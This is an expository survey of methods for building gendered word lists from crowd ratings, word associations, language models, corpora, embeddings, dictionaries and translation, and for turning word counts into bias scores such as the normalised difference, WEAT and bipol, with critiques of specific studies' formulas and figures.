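People will supply stereotypes when asked for them. Raters in Herdağdelen and Baroni's study gave "feel cold" a score of −1.20 and "get assistance" −1.33, which marks both as feminine. They may never have connected either phrase with women if nobody had asked. A program that uses these scores will count "feel cold" as feminine language even in a story about a man freezing on a mountain.

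Herdağdelen and Baroni reply that their aim is to record stereotypes. They argue that software that deals with people should have information about what people expect of women and men, whether or not those expectations are right, and that recording the expectations explicitly helps to keep them separate from facts. This is a good defence of using the list to detect stereotypes, but not of using it to work out whether a text is about women or to decide what women are like.

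Some evidence also suggests that raters do not find gender in everything. In the study by Jankowiak and colleagues, the neutral English nouns averaged 4.01 for both femininity and masculinity, almost exactly the midpoint of 4. The wording of the question can also help. Bem asked students about American society, so they could report a stereotype without agreeing with it.

Another solution is not to mention gender to the raters. Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) did this in *Shirtless and Dangerous*, which compared male and female characters in 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction from the website Wattpad. They took stereotypes, such as violent and arrogant men or domestic and submissive women, from earlier research on television, films and social media. Crowd workers judged only how strongly a word related to a trait. For "violent", the instructions gave "kill" as an example of a strongly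 related word, "scratch" as related, "resist" as weakly related and "laugh" as unrelated.

The candidates were the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives in the stories. Three workers judged each word for each trait, and a word was listed under a trait if at least two of them called it related or strongly related. The workers were unanimous 85% of the time. This is much higher than the 44% above, probably because it is easier to say whether "kill" is violent than whether it is masculine. The whole lexicon cost $630.

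Even so, three raters are not many when most candidates don't belong on the list. Suppose that 1,900 of the 2,000 words are unrelated to violence, and that each worker wrongly accepts one in ten of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 53 of these words (2.8%) will be accepted by at least two of the three workers and end up on the list.

The paper's description of the lexicon lists 15 traits, and $630 is exactly the price of 15 at the stated rates, but the results cover 16. The extra trait is "weak", which shows the largest difference in the direction of women.

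Because the lexicon did not assign words to women or men, the results could contradict stereotypes. Earlier research had linked beauty with women, but Fast and colleagues found that words for beauty went slightly more often with male characters, after adjusting for how often each gender appeared. "Beautiful" described women about three times as often as men, but "hot", "dreamy" and "attractive" described men more often. If a crowd had labelled all of these words feminine and a program had counted them, descriptions of attractive men would have made the stories look more feminine.

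### Scores from word associations

*Exploring Human Gender Stereotypes with Word Association Test* (Du, Wu and Lan, 2019) also used data from people who had not been asked about gender. In a word association test, people see a word and write down the first words that come to mind. Du and colleagues took the answers of 83,863 people to 12,217 words and linked two words whenever one had prompted the other, with stronger links for pairs that came up more often.

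They then chose ten pairs of group terms, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother". Each male term started with a masculine value of 1, each female term with a feminine value of 1, and all other words with 0. These values spread along the links in repeated rounds:

new values = α × (values arriving from linked words) + (1 − α) × starting values

The values a word receives depend on the strength of its links, scaled down for words with many links. Du and colleagues set α to 0.99, which lets the values spread far. After enough rounds, the values stop changing. The published formula for a word's final score contains exponentials and a logarithm, but these cancel out, leaving the masculine value minus the feminine value.

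For occupations, the scores correlated at 0.58 with the proportions of women and men in US census data and at 0.66 with crowd workers' ratings. Scores from word embeddings correlated as strongly with the census data (0.58 and 0.59, depending on the formula) but less strongly with the ratings (0.57). Leaving out two of the ten pairs made little difference. Vankrunkelsven and colleagues could also predict their gender ratings of Dutch words accurately from word associations.

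A word's score can still be odd, because people associate words for all sorts of reasons. "Building" scores as masculine because people link both men and buildings with "tall". "Son" leads to "some", which merely sounds similar. Association scores are an easy way to find candidates a researcher would not have thought of, but someone should check why each word scored as it did before adding it to a list.

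### Who the raters are and when they answered

Women seem to see slightly more gender in words than men do. In the study by Jankowiak and colleagues, women rated stereotypically feminine English nouns 5.52 for femininity on average, and men rated them 5.28. This difference could move a few words across a cut-off, but it hardly affects the averages of a mixed group. Women made up 72% of the raters in the study by Scott and colleagues. If the gap was the same there, an evenly split group would have given averages only about 0.05 points closer to neutral.

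Age, education and country may matter more, but the raters in these studies are too similar to tell. Scott and colleagues' raters came from the University of Glasgow community and were 22 years old on average. Jankowiak and colleagues accepted only people aged 18 to 40 and excluded non-binary and transgender people because they wanted to compare women with men. Herdağdelen and Baroni did not record their raters' gender.

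Ratings also go out of date, though perhaps slowly. The ratings of Scott and colleagues have a correlation of 0.96 with the earlier set in the table, which dates from 2004, across the 336 words the two sets share. But a correlation does not detect a change that affects all words equally. If every word had moved halfway towards neutral since 2004, the correlation would be just as high, and many words would no longer meet the cut-off.

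The safest course is to collect new crowd ratings. Cryan, Tang and colleagues did this in *Detecting Gender Stereotypes* (2020) to revise older trait words before comparing the word-list approach with trained classifiers. Fast and colleagues paid 0.7 cents per judgement. At that price, 33 ratings for each of the 82 entries on the 2011 job-advertisement list would cost about $19. Fair pay would be higher today, but a company that sells a checker could still afford it.

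### Language models as raters

Language models can rate words even more cheaply than a crowd can. Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, asked eight models the questions Scott and colleagues had asked people, then compared the answers with the human ratings. The models generally agreed with people less on gender than on how pleasant or concrete a word is. GPT-4o and its smaller version did best overall, but both are now old, so current models may do better.

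Different models also give different ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten models rate more than 100,000 words for 14 qualities, five times each. They separated the variation in ratings into differences between words that all the models share, some models' tendency to rate every word higher, differences between models on particular words, and random variation. Differences on particular words accounted for 34% of the variation in the gender ratings, the highest figure for any of the 14 qualities, compared with 5% for how positive a word is. Two researchers who use different models will therefore get noticeably different lists of gendered words, even if they correct for a model that rates every word as slightly more masculine.

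Word associations from models have a similar problem. *The "LLM World of Words" English free association norms* (2024) describes networks built from the associations of three models. For 50 words related to women or men, the researchers measured how strongly related words activated them in each network. The results correlated at 0.33 to 0.67 with those from a network built from people's associations. Model ratings may be good enough to narrow down thousands of candidates, but a list meant to record what people think still needs people to rate the remaining words.

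## Extracting, extending or translating lists by machine

Raters can judge only the words a researcher shows them, so the researcher first needs candidates. A program can find them in the texts being studied, in word embeddings or in dictionaries, and a language model can write a whole list.

### Words that go with one group

To extract a list from a collection of texts, a researcher splits the texts by the group they describe, compares how often each word occurs in the two parts, and keeps the words whose frequencies differ most. Chang and McKeown (2019), in *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language*, did this with 15,917 celebrity news articles and 283,973 student reviews of computer science professors. They determined the gender of the people named in each article's topic tags from the pronouns in the introductions of their Wikipedia pages, which worked for all 80 tags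 they checked by hand. They determined each professor's gender by counting the pronouns in all of that professor's reviews.

Women were the subject of 67% of the celebrity news articles but 28% of the reviews, so Chang and McKeown randomly removed texts about the more common gender until the two were equal. They then tested whether each word leaned further towards one gender than chance would explain. They divided the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of words tested, to keep out neutral words that leaned one way by luck. More than 500 words still passed in the celebrity news and more than 200 in the reviews.

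Many of the results are unsurprising. "Gown" and "hair" were associated with female celebrities, and "movie" and "director" with male ones. Students used "caring" and "rude" more for female professors, and "brilliant" and "arrogant" more for male ones. But "husband" was identified as a female word and "wife" as a male one, because articles about female celebrities mention their husbands. "Assault" and "misconduct" were identified as male, presumably because of news about accusations at the time. An extracted list contains whatever words accompany a group in those texts, so someone still has to separate the group terms, the attribute terms and the words that reflect current news.

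The words extracted also depend on how the researcher splits the texts. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared female and male Democratic senators' speeches on abortion, and the clearest difference was whether they spoke of a "woman" or a "mother". Splitting by speaker finds words that women use, which may not be the words people use about women.

### Odds ratios and the problem of rare words

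The odds of a word are the number of times it occurs divided by the number of other words in the text. The odds ratio is the word's odds in one set of texts divided by its odds in another. In Senate speeches on abortion from 1999 and 2000, Monroe and colleagues found that the odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat. The ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4, although "baby" seems more informative. Rare words easily get extreme ratios by chance, and a word that only one side uses gets an infinite ratio. Adding 0.5 to every count removes the infinite ratios but leaves obscure words at the top of the ranking.

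Their remedy is to add a prior, which is an estimate of how often each word occurs in general, taken from a larger background collection. The log-odds ratio with a prior is

δ = log[(a + α) / (A + α₀ − a − α)] − log[(b + α) / (B + α₀ − b − α)]

where a and b are the word's counts in the two sets of texts, A and B are the total numbers of words in those sets, α is the word's count in the background collection, and α₀ is the size of that collection. Researchers can scale the background counts up or down to make the prior stronger or weaker. They then divide δ by its approximate standard error:

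z = δ / √(1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α))

The table gives an invented example with 100,000 words about women, 100,000 about men and a background collection scaled to 100,000.

| Word | About women | About men | Background | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with prior | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday | 7 | 1 | 20 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| harpist | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| gentle | 60 | 20 | 40 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.1 |
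| the | 6,250 | 6,000 | 6,100 | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.7 |

"Tuesday" has the highest odds ratio, based on only eight occurrences. Because the word is fairly common elsewhere, the prior adds 20 to both counts, which almost removes the difference. "Harpist" is rare everywhere, so the prior adds little and the word still has the highest ratio. It drops only when we divide by the standard error, which is large for rare words. The prior also helps with very common words such as "the", which would otherwise have a z of 2.4, above the usual threshold of 1.96. In the Senate speeches, the prior removed "the", "of" and "not" from the 20 most Republican words and added "infant" and "brutal".

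The strength of the prior is a judgement call. *Fightin' Words* used the equivalent of 500 words per party per day, which made almost no difference for topics that senators discussed at length but outweighed the data for topics they rarely mentioned. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) compares stories that a language model wrote about different castes and religions, and uses the full set of those stories as its prior, which is very strong. If two groups' stories are equally long and a word occurs ten times in one set and never in the other, the background includes those ten occurrences, so the adjusted counts are at best 20 and 10. The odds ratio therefore cannot go much above 2, however one-sided the word's use is. The z-scores can still rank the words, but the size of the ratio means little.

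Extraction can find stereotypes that nobody thought to list. In a worked example in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), the odds of "rice" are about 43 times as high in a model's recommendations for Asian women as in those for white men. *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) instead starts from existing lists of stereotyped traits and computes one odds ratio for each list, after adding 1 to the counts. Rare words are less of a problem in this method because a whole list has a larger count than a single word.

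### Scoring the texts that supplied the words

If a researcher extracts a list from some texts and then uses it to score the same texts, the result is partly circular. The words are on the list because they differ between the two groups in those texts, so the score is bound to show a difference.

If a list is made of the words that lean most towards one set of texts, it can show a difference between two sets even when they differ only by chance. Suppose someone sorts articles into two piles by flipping a coin. The articles contain 1,000 words that occur 40 times each, and every occurrence is equally likely to land in either pile. The 50 words that lean most towards the first pile will occur about 26 or 27 times each there and 13 or 14 times in the second. A score based on those 50 words would show them to be about twice as common in the first pile, purely by chance.

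A strict significance test keeps out most such words, but extracting the list from half of the articles and scoring the other half is safer. In the coin example, the difference would then disappear. Splitting the articles doesn't make the list suitable for other kinds of text, though. When Chang and McKeown grouped words by meaning, one group from celebrity news had 25 clothing words and one from student reviews of professors had 13 words about communication, all associated with women. A list from the celebrity news would mostly miss how students describe their professors.

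### Adding words that are close in an embedding

A program can also extend a trusted list. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, wanted to list terms such as "chairman", which name one sex even when the person's sex is unknown. They started with 86 terms from a United Nations guideline and, for each one, took the 100 words with the most similar embeddings. They report 8,600 distinct candidates, but the real number is probably lower, because 8,600 is exactly 86 times 100 and "salesman" and "businessman" surely share some neighbours.

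Most neighbours do not belong on the list. "Salesperson", for example, may well be close to "salesman", but it is the word the guideline would recommend. Doughman and Khreich therefore kept only candidates that contained "man", which removed "feminine" but kept "womanly". An annotator then checked the remaining candidates, which was necessary because "manager", "German" and "command" also contain "man". The final list had 145 terms. If all the original terms stayed on it, the search added 59, or fewer than one for every 100 candidates. The search could not have added "waitress" or "heiress", because neither contains "man".

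They used a similar filter to find new coinages such as "man-bread" in Urban Dictionary, a website where anyone can define slang. Of more than 2 million words, about 25,000 contained a gendered string such as "man", and about 2,500 of those had at least 100 positive votes. After reading the definitions, they kept around 500. They chose the vote threshold to select words close to general use. It would have excluded "man-sip", one of the examples they give, which had 14 votes.

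Attribute terms can't be filtered by spelling, and the neighbours of "gentle" may include "harsh", since opposites often occur in the same contexts. The textbook chapter *Lexicons for Sentiment, Affect, and Connotation* describes a better clue for evaluative words, which is that adjectives joined with "and" are usually both positive or both negative ("fair and legitimate"), while those joined with "but" usually differ ("fair but brutal"). This clue works less well for gender, because a person can be "gentle and ambitious", which joins a stereotypically feminine trait to a stereotypically masculine one.

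### Looking for gender in dictionary definitions

A program can identify group terms from dictionary definitions, which define a nun as a woman and a monk as a man. *Inferring Gender* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) describes a dictionary method with accuracies of 87% and 84%. The program reads the first 20 words of each of a word's first four definitions and counts words from five pairs, such as "woman" and "man" or "wife" and "husband". It labels the word feminine if there are more female words and neutral if there is a tie. The final label is a majority vote among three dictionaries. Words that end in "-man" or "-woman" get their label from the ending, because WordNet defines a businessman as "a person".

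The 87% comes from 134 nouns that Bartl and Leavy had chosen for their clear gender. They also used these nouns to pick the best settings, such as the limit of 20 words, so the figure is probably a little too high for new words.

The 84% comes from a harder test. Bartl and Leavy took 12,643 nouns from 1,000 random Wikipedia articles and kept the 515 that at least one dictionary had marked as gendered. People labelled 310 of these as neutral, so a program that called every noun neutral would have been right 60% of the time. WordNet alone scored 63% and Dictionary.com 61%, so most of the improvement came from Merriam-Webster, which scored 82%. The test leaves out any gendered noun that all three dictionaries missed, so it cannot show how many there are.

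The mistakes come from the definitions. "Nurse" and "soprano" came out as feminine, and "crew" came out as masculine because its WordNet definition mentions "men manning a racing shell". "Widow" can come out as neutral because its definition mentions both a woman and her husband. "Pope" can too, because a dictionary may omit that the pope is a man.

### Asking a language model for the list

Görge and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3-70B, write lists of group terms. They instructed the models to give correctly spelled words that refer to the group or its members and to no other group. They also told the models to leave out stereotypes such as "nurse", personal names, and combinations such as "male developer", which a program might count twice. Each model produced 300 words per group in each of 15 runs.

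For comparison, the researchers used a popular list of 222 pairs of female and male words. One member of the team checked it against the same rules and kept 171 pairs.

| List | Female words | Share of the 171 covered | Male words | Share of the 171 covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 589 | 53% | 426 | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,154 | 80% | 1,358 | 84% |
| GPT-4.1, after selection and checking | 142 | 56% | 142 | 56% |

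GPT-4.1 covered more of the reference list, partly because it repeated itself less and produced more words. The researchers kept the words from its output that were most frequent in the texts they planned to score, which gave 324 pairs. The checker removed 182 of these, more than half, although the model's instructions included the rules. Both models are old now, and newer ones may follow the rules better.

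The checker removed "manager" and "manageress", a pair that had also caused problems for Jentzsch and Turan. The checker also removed "respected" from the list for old people and "European" from the list for Christians, because these words are associated with the groups but don't name them. Only 18 of the 100 candidates for Buddhism remained. The list for middle age kept 19 words, compared with 83 for youth, because words like "parent" fit people of many ages. With only one checker, we can't tell how many of these decisions a second person would have made differently.

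Choosing words by their frequency in the texts to be scored is also slightly circular, though this is a much less serious problem than choosing words because they differ between groups. It keeps out words that would never match anything. Ranking by frequency didn't work for religion, where common but vague words such as "community" rose to the top of the list for Christianity, so the researchers kept the order in which the model had produced the words.

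A newer project uses a language model only to suggest words. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) combines 170 physical attributes from the model with 96 from six novels and 50 that people wrote. The model's attributes covered a broad range, and those from the novels were more unusual. Then 304 people rated how gendered the attributes were, so the model's gender associations did not determine where a word belonged.

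*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to having models rate words, warns that a company can withdraw a commercial model. Other researchers could then still use a published list, but they could not repeat the procedure to add another group.

### Translating a list

Lists in languages other than English are often short, as bipol's are, and the easiest way to get a longer one is to translate an English list. Hansson and Mavromatakis (2021) did this for Swedish job advertisements in their student thesis, *Responsible Women and Analytical Men*. They compared Google Translate with a method based on word frequencies and one based on embeddings, and found the embedding method the most consistent. They had no established Swedish list to check the results against, however, and consistency alone doesn't show that a translation is correct.

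With the embedding-based list, Swedish advertisements contained more feminine than masculine words, whether men or women held most of the jobs. The choice of words on the list could easily explain this result. On the 2011 English list, for example, "respon\*" is feminine, and "ansvar", the Swedish word for responsibility, is as common in job advertisements as its English counterpart. Comparing employers is more informative because such common words affect the counts for all of them. Technical universities used more masculine words, and universities with a broader range of subjects used more feminine ones. As in the English advertisements, however, the work itself may explain part of the difference.

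Stems need particular care in translation because they can match unrelated words. The natural Swedish version of "lead\*" is "led\*", which matches "leda" (to lead) but also "ledig" (vacant), which is likely to appear in job advertisements.

Swedish is a fairly easy case, because its adjectives and job titles rarely change with a person's gender. In Spanish, an ambitious man is "ambicioso" and an ambitious woman "ambiciosa". If the translated list has only "ambicioso", the program will miss every use of "ambiciosa". Adding the second form fixes this, but the researcher can't infer the person's gender from the ending. "Una persona ambiciosa" can be a man, since the adjective agrees with the feminine noun "persona".

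Translating "his" and "her" into French as "son" and "sa" causes errors because the French words agree with the thing owned, not the owner. "Sa voiture" can mean his car or her car, so a program that treats "sa" as a female word counts possessions with feminine nouns, whoever owns them. Masculine plurals such as "étudiants" (students) can include women, so counting them as male words inflates the male total.

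Translation software can also choose the wrong form. In an older test by AlgorithmWatch, Google Translate often got a woman's occupation right only because the target language had one word for both genders, such as Italian "insegnante" (teacher). It sometimes did better when nearby words were feminine, but entries on a word list have no nearby words. A translated list is therefore best treated as a set of candidates. A fluent speaker can add missing forms and remove words like "sa", and people who live with the stereotypes in question can then rate the remaining attribute terms.

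## Turning word counts into a score

A program scores a text by finding and counting the listed words, then using a formula to turn the counts into a number. Choices at either step can change which of two texts scores as more biased.

### Finding the listed words

The program first splits the text into words, a step called tokenising. It usually converts capitals to lower case and removes punctuation too, so that "She" and "she," both match the entry "she". If it only splits at spaces, "she's" and "husband." match no entry.

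Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, searched 8,992 real letters with patterns that also catch plurals, verb tenses, contractions and punctuation. They wanted to hide each applicant's gender by replacing every male term with its female counterpart, and a single missed "he's" could reveal it. If the goal is only to count words, missing a few is acceptable as long as the program misses male and female words equally often.

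The gender counts that Alkhaled and colleagues print for bipol include "he" and "him" but not "his". The female list includes "her", which corresponds to both "him" and "his". One of their example sentences says that a nurse should wear "his or her mask", which they count as one male and one female word. With the printed lists, the program would find only the female one.

Inflected forms cause similar gaps, since a list that contains only "mother" misses "mothers". The researcher can list every form, use stems, or have a program reduce each word to its dictionary form. The last option is convenient but can merge words that should stay separate, such as the adjective "driven" and the verb "drive".

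Phrases need a separate rule from single words. Bipol's female list includes "old" and "significant", probably because "old lady" and "significant other" were shortened to their first words. Both appear among words for a girlfriend, such as "sweetheart" and "darling", where a thesaurus would have the full phrases. A program that keeps only the first word of each phrase counts every use of "old" and "significant" as female, including in "old house" and "significant result".

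The rules that Muthukumarana and colleagues used for counting words in their bedtime stories are a good model. Their program matches whole phrases and doesn't count the words inside a phrase again. A word that belongs to two lists counts once for each, but only once if the researchers combine the lists. The program also drops negated words, which it detects from the grammar and from negating words up to three words away. For example, it drops "brave" in "not brave" and doesn't count the phrase as a word for cowardice.

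### Differences, rates and shares

Suppose a text has n words, of which m are on the masculine list and f on the feminine list. The simplest scores are:

- the raw difference, m − f
- the difference per 100 words, 100 × (m − f) / n
- the normalised difference, |m − f| / (m + f), where the vertical bars mean that a negative result loses its minus sign

Here are the scores for two invented texts:

| | Words | Masculine | Feminine | Raw difference | Per 100 words | Normalised difference |
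| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text A | 100 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Text B | 400 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

B is more skewed than A by the raw difference, but B is also four times as long. The other two scores rank A as more skewed.

The difference per 100 words and the normalised difference can give very different results for the same text. A 10,000-word washing machine manual that uses "he" three times and never mentions a woman has a difference of only 0.03 per 100 words, because it hardly mentions people. Its normalised difference is 1, the maximum, because the few people it mentions are all men. The difference per 100 words is more useful for measuring how much one-sided wording a reader will come across, and the normalised difference for measuring how evenly a text divides its mentions.

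The normalised difference tends to exaggerate bias in short texts. A text with a single listed word always scores 1, whichever list the word is on. Even if every listed word is equally likely to be masculine or feminine, the average score is 0.5 for texts with two listed words, 0.25 for texts with ten and 0.08 for texts with a hundred. A collection of short comments will therefore look more biased than a collection of long articles, even if neither favours men or women overall. Comparisons are only safe between texts with similar numbers of listed words, or after working out the score expected by chance.

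*Who Gets Which Message?* shows what this can do in practice. The study had three language models write short messages about energy policy for men and for women, and scored how forceful each message was. One part of the score is

(H − L) / (H + L)

where H and L are the numbers of verbs that suggest high and low agency. This is a normalised difference that keeps its sign, so it runs from −1 to 1. The study scores certainty in the same way, by comparing words such as "will" and "must" with hedges such as "might" and "can". Many of the messages it prints as examples score exactly 1 or −1. One gets the lowest possible score for certainty, apparently because it says that clean energy "can boost your health". Another gets the highest possible score for agency, apparently because the program took the noun "storms" for a forceful verb.

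A text with no listed words is even more awkward, because the formula divides zero by zero. The researcher can leave the text out or give it a score of 0, and the choice can matter a lot. In the same study, the messages that Llama 3.3 wrote for women have an average agency score of 0.66 and an average certainty score of −0.32. Commands such as "join us" add about 0.22 to the total, so it should be about 0.55, but the reported total is −0.01. This discrepancy would make sense if the study left messages without any listed verb out of the agency average but counted them as 0 in the total. In that case, the 0.66 describes only the roughly 15% of these messages that contained a listed verb.

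With many texts, the researcher also has to choose whether to score each text and average the scores, or add up all the counts and compute one score. If one text mentions only a man and another mentions only a woman, equally often, each has a normalised difference of 1. The average is therefore 1, which reflects how one-sided the individual texts are. The combined score is 0 because the total counts are equal, so the collection as a whole is balanced.

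### Averaging word ratings

If people have rated how feminine or masculine each word is, the program can use the ratings directly instead of sorting words into two lists. The score is the weighted mean

Σ c(w) r(w) / Σ c(w)

where c(w) is the number of times the word w occurs, r(w) is its rating, and Σ means adding up over all rated words. Suppose a story contains "lullaby" twice, "kitchen" once and "hammer" once, with invented ratings of 2, 3 and 6 on a scale from 1 (very feminine) to 7 (very masculine). The mean is (2 + 2 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 3.25, a little on the feminine side of the neutral rating of 4.

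The weighted mean avoids a cut-off, so a slightly feminine word counts only slightly. However, neutral words dilute the score. If the story also contains four words rated 4, the mean moves to 3.63, although readers would not find the story any less feminine. Large sets of ratings cover many neutral words, so differences between texts can look tiny. If masculine words are rated 1, feminine words are rated −1 and all other words are unrated, the weighted mean equals the signed normalised difference.

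### How often a word occurs near female and male terms

The scores so far describe a whole text. To find out whether a particular word, such as "doctor", goes with men or women, Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, compared how often it occurs near female and male terms. For a set g of female or male terms, they define

P(w|g) = [c(w,g) / Σ c(wᵢ,g)] / [c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ)]

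where c(w,g) is the number of times w occurs near a term from g, Σ c(wᵢ,g) is the same number added up over all words, c(g) is the number of times terms from g occur, and Σ c(wᵢ) is the total number of words. The score is

bias(w) = log[P(w|f) / P(w|m)]

A positive score means the word is more strongly associated with female terms, a negative score with male terms, and 0 is meant to be neutral.

A text that mentions men more often will have more of every word near male terms, so the formula has to correct for this. As printed, it does so twice. Suppose a collection has 1,000 female terms with 10,000 words near them, and 2,000 male terms with 20,000 words near them. "Doctor" occurs 10 times near female terms and 40 times near male ones, so it makes up 0.1% of the words near female terms and 0.2% of those near male terms. The ratio is 0.5, which gives a score of log 0.5 = −0.69. This score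 already accounts for the larger number of male terms, but the printed formula also divides by c(g), which doubles the ratio to 1 and changes the score to 0. The extra correction shifts every word's score by the same amount, so the words stay in the same order, but a score of 0 no longer means neutral.

Bordia and Bowman tried two definitions of "near". One counts the ten words on either side equally. The other has no limit, but a word's weight falls by 5% with each step away. They averaged the absolute scores of all the words in a collection. For the Penn Treebank, an old collection of articles, the average was 0.83 with the ten-word window and 3.81 without a limit. For a collection of news articles, the figures were 0.72 and 0.77. A score of this kind therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the window.

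They used the same score to compare training data with text from a small language model trained on that data. With the ten-word window, the generated text had a lower average score than the training data for all three collections.

Like an odds ratio, the log ratio is unstable for rare words.

### WEAT

WEAT measures how close words are by the cosine, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The association of a word w with men rather than women is

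s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the male terms) − (mean cosine of w with the female terms)

WEAT compares the associations of two lists of other words, such as science terms (X) and arts terms (Y). The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over both lists)

Suppose a very short list has two science terms with associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts terms with associations of −0.04 and −0.08. The means are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. Dividing this by the standard deviation of all four associations, 0.084, gives an effect size of 1.67.

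To test whether the difference could be due to chance, the researcher divides the four words into two pairs in every possible way and checks how often a division gives a difference at least as large. There are six ways to divide them, and only the original gives a difference of at least 0.14, so the p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. This is the lowest p-value two lists of two words can give, so lists this short cannot produce a significant result.

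A large effect size means that the associations of the words on the two lists barely overlap, which can happen even if every word is almost neutral. If all four associations were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and the effect size would still be 1.67.

Cosines can also reflect shared contexts that have little to do with gender, as Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. In their Wikipedia data, "nurse" seemed female partly because both it and the female terms often occur with "midwife" and "matron". They suggest adding up a word's direct associations with the female and male terms instead. For a list of occupations, this method matched the real shares of women in American jobs better than cosines did, for every type of embedding they tried. However, the measure that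 best matches job statistics may not be the right one for detecting stereotypes.

### Bipol

Bipol combines a classifier with word lists. The classifier, which makes mistakes of its own, first labels each text in a dataset as biased or unbiased. The share it labels as biased is

b_c = (tp + fp) / (tp + fp + tn + fn)

where tp and fp are the texts it rightly and wrongly calls biased, and tn and fn are those it rightly and wrongly calls unbiased.

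The program then looks for listed words in the texts the classifier called biased. On each axis, such as gender or religion, it takes the difference between the two most frequent groups and divides it by the number of listed words for all groups on that axis. The imbalance b_s is the average of this over axes and texts:

b_s = (1/r) Σ (1/q) Σ |a − c| / d

Here r is the number of texts the classifier called biased, q is the number of axes, a and c are the counts for the two most frequent groups on an axis, and d is the total for the axis. The inner sum runs over axes and the outer one over texts. Finally, the bipol score is

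b = b_c × b_s if b_s is above 0, and b = b_c if b_s is 0.

In one of the test sets that Alkhaled and colleagues used, the classifier labeled 25,075 of 102,011 texts as biased, so b_c is 0.246. With a b_s of 0.925, the score is 0.227.

With two groups, |a − c| / d is the normalised difference, so it has the same problem with short texts. Alkhaled and colleagues note that a text with one "he" and no "she" scores (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, and a text with 1,000 "he" and no "she" also scores (1,000 − 0) / 1,000 = 1. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, the score is the same if all the words are "she". They therefore publish the count of every listed word with the score, so readers can see how many words there were and which group they referred to.

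With three groups, the formula misses some obvious imbalances. If a text mentions Christians and Muslims five times each and never mentions Hindus, the imbalance score is 0 because the two most frequent groups have equal counts.

The formula also doesn't cover texts that have no listed words for an axis. If an empty axis counted as 0, a text that mentioned only gender could score at most 1/3, because there are three axes. Since b_s was above 0.9 for most datasets, the program must leave empty axes out.

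Averaging over texts is another reason for these high values. On the same test set, with a different classifier, the published word counts add up to roughly 10,300 male and 5,600 female words, a normalised difference of about 0.30, but the reported b_s is 0.92. That score also covers race and religion, but most of the gap probably comes from comments that mention only a man or only a woman. A dataset split equally between these two kinds of comment would have a b_s of 1.

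Because b_s is usually close to 1, it has little influence on the final score. The dataset with the highest bipol score, a collection of offensive posts and jokes, had a b_s of only 0.71. It ranked highest because the classifier labelled about three quarters of its texts as biased.

The rule for a b_s of 0 can raise a dataset's bias score when its word counts become equal. Suppose the classifier calls 10 of 100 texts biased, and each of the ten has 11 male and 10 female words. Then b_s is 1/21 and the score is 0.1 × 1/21 = 0.005. If someone removes one male word from each of the ten texts, b_s falls to 0 and the score rises to 0.1, which is 21 times as high. The rule presumably exists so that a dataset doesn't get a perfect score just because the lists lack the right words, but it treats perfectly balanced texts the same way.

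For example, one classifier labeled two or three of 1,204 passages from a reading-comprehension dataset as biased. Their b_s was 0, so the score was equal to b_c, or 0.002.

### Crossing two lists

Some studies combine a list of evaluative words with a list of group terms, or another way of telling whom a text is about, to check whether writers describe women in more emotional or more flattering language than men. The simplest score is the share of adjectives about each group that are evaluative. Studies need shares rather than raw counts because the groups are rarely the same size.

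For *Wikigender*, Bolón Brun, Gullón Altés and colleagues (2022) collected 1.4 million English Wikipedia biographies, only 17% of them about women. They classified the adjectives in the introductions using a subjectivity lexicon that labels words as positive, negative or neutral and as strongly or weakly subjective. The overall share of adjectives in each category was very similar for women and men.

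The researchers then chose equal numbers of women and men from each occupation and trained a model to guess the person's gender from 114 common adjectives. It was right 54.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The five adjectives that pointed most strongly to a woman were "beautiful", "profit", "cross", "creative" and "romantic". The five that pointed most strongly to a man were "offensive", "certain", "hard", "defensive" and "diplomatic". According to the lexicon, most of the women's words are strongly subjective and positive, while most of the men's are weakly subjective and negative. The researchers conclude that introductions about women are more likely to be subjective.

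The ten words are weak evidence for this. Athletes were the largest group in the data, and in their biographies "offensive" and "defensive" usually describe a team position, not an insult or a bad mood. "Profit" probably comes from "non-profit", and "cross" from "Red Cross" or "cross-country". Without these words, little is left besides "beautiful", "creative" and "romantic". The overall shares, which use many more words, hardly differ.

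A model's weights are also hard to read as a bias score. When the study added nouns, "midfielder" got one of the strongest weights toward a woman, although it is more common in biographies of men. Biographies with "midfielder" usually also contain "football" or "footballer", which have strong weights toward a man, and the weight for "midfielder" partly offsets theirs.

### Scoring what language models write

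Much of the recent work on generated text follows Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*. They first had ChatGPT write 120 reference letters, giving it only a name, a gender, an age and an occupation. This was too little text to compare single words, so they counted words from nine lists and computed an odds ratio for each list. A value above 1 means that the words were more typical of letters for men:

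| List | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- |
| Masculine | 1.25 |
| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
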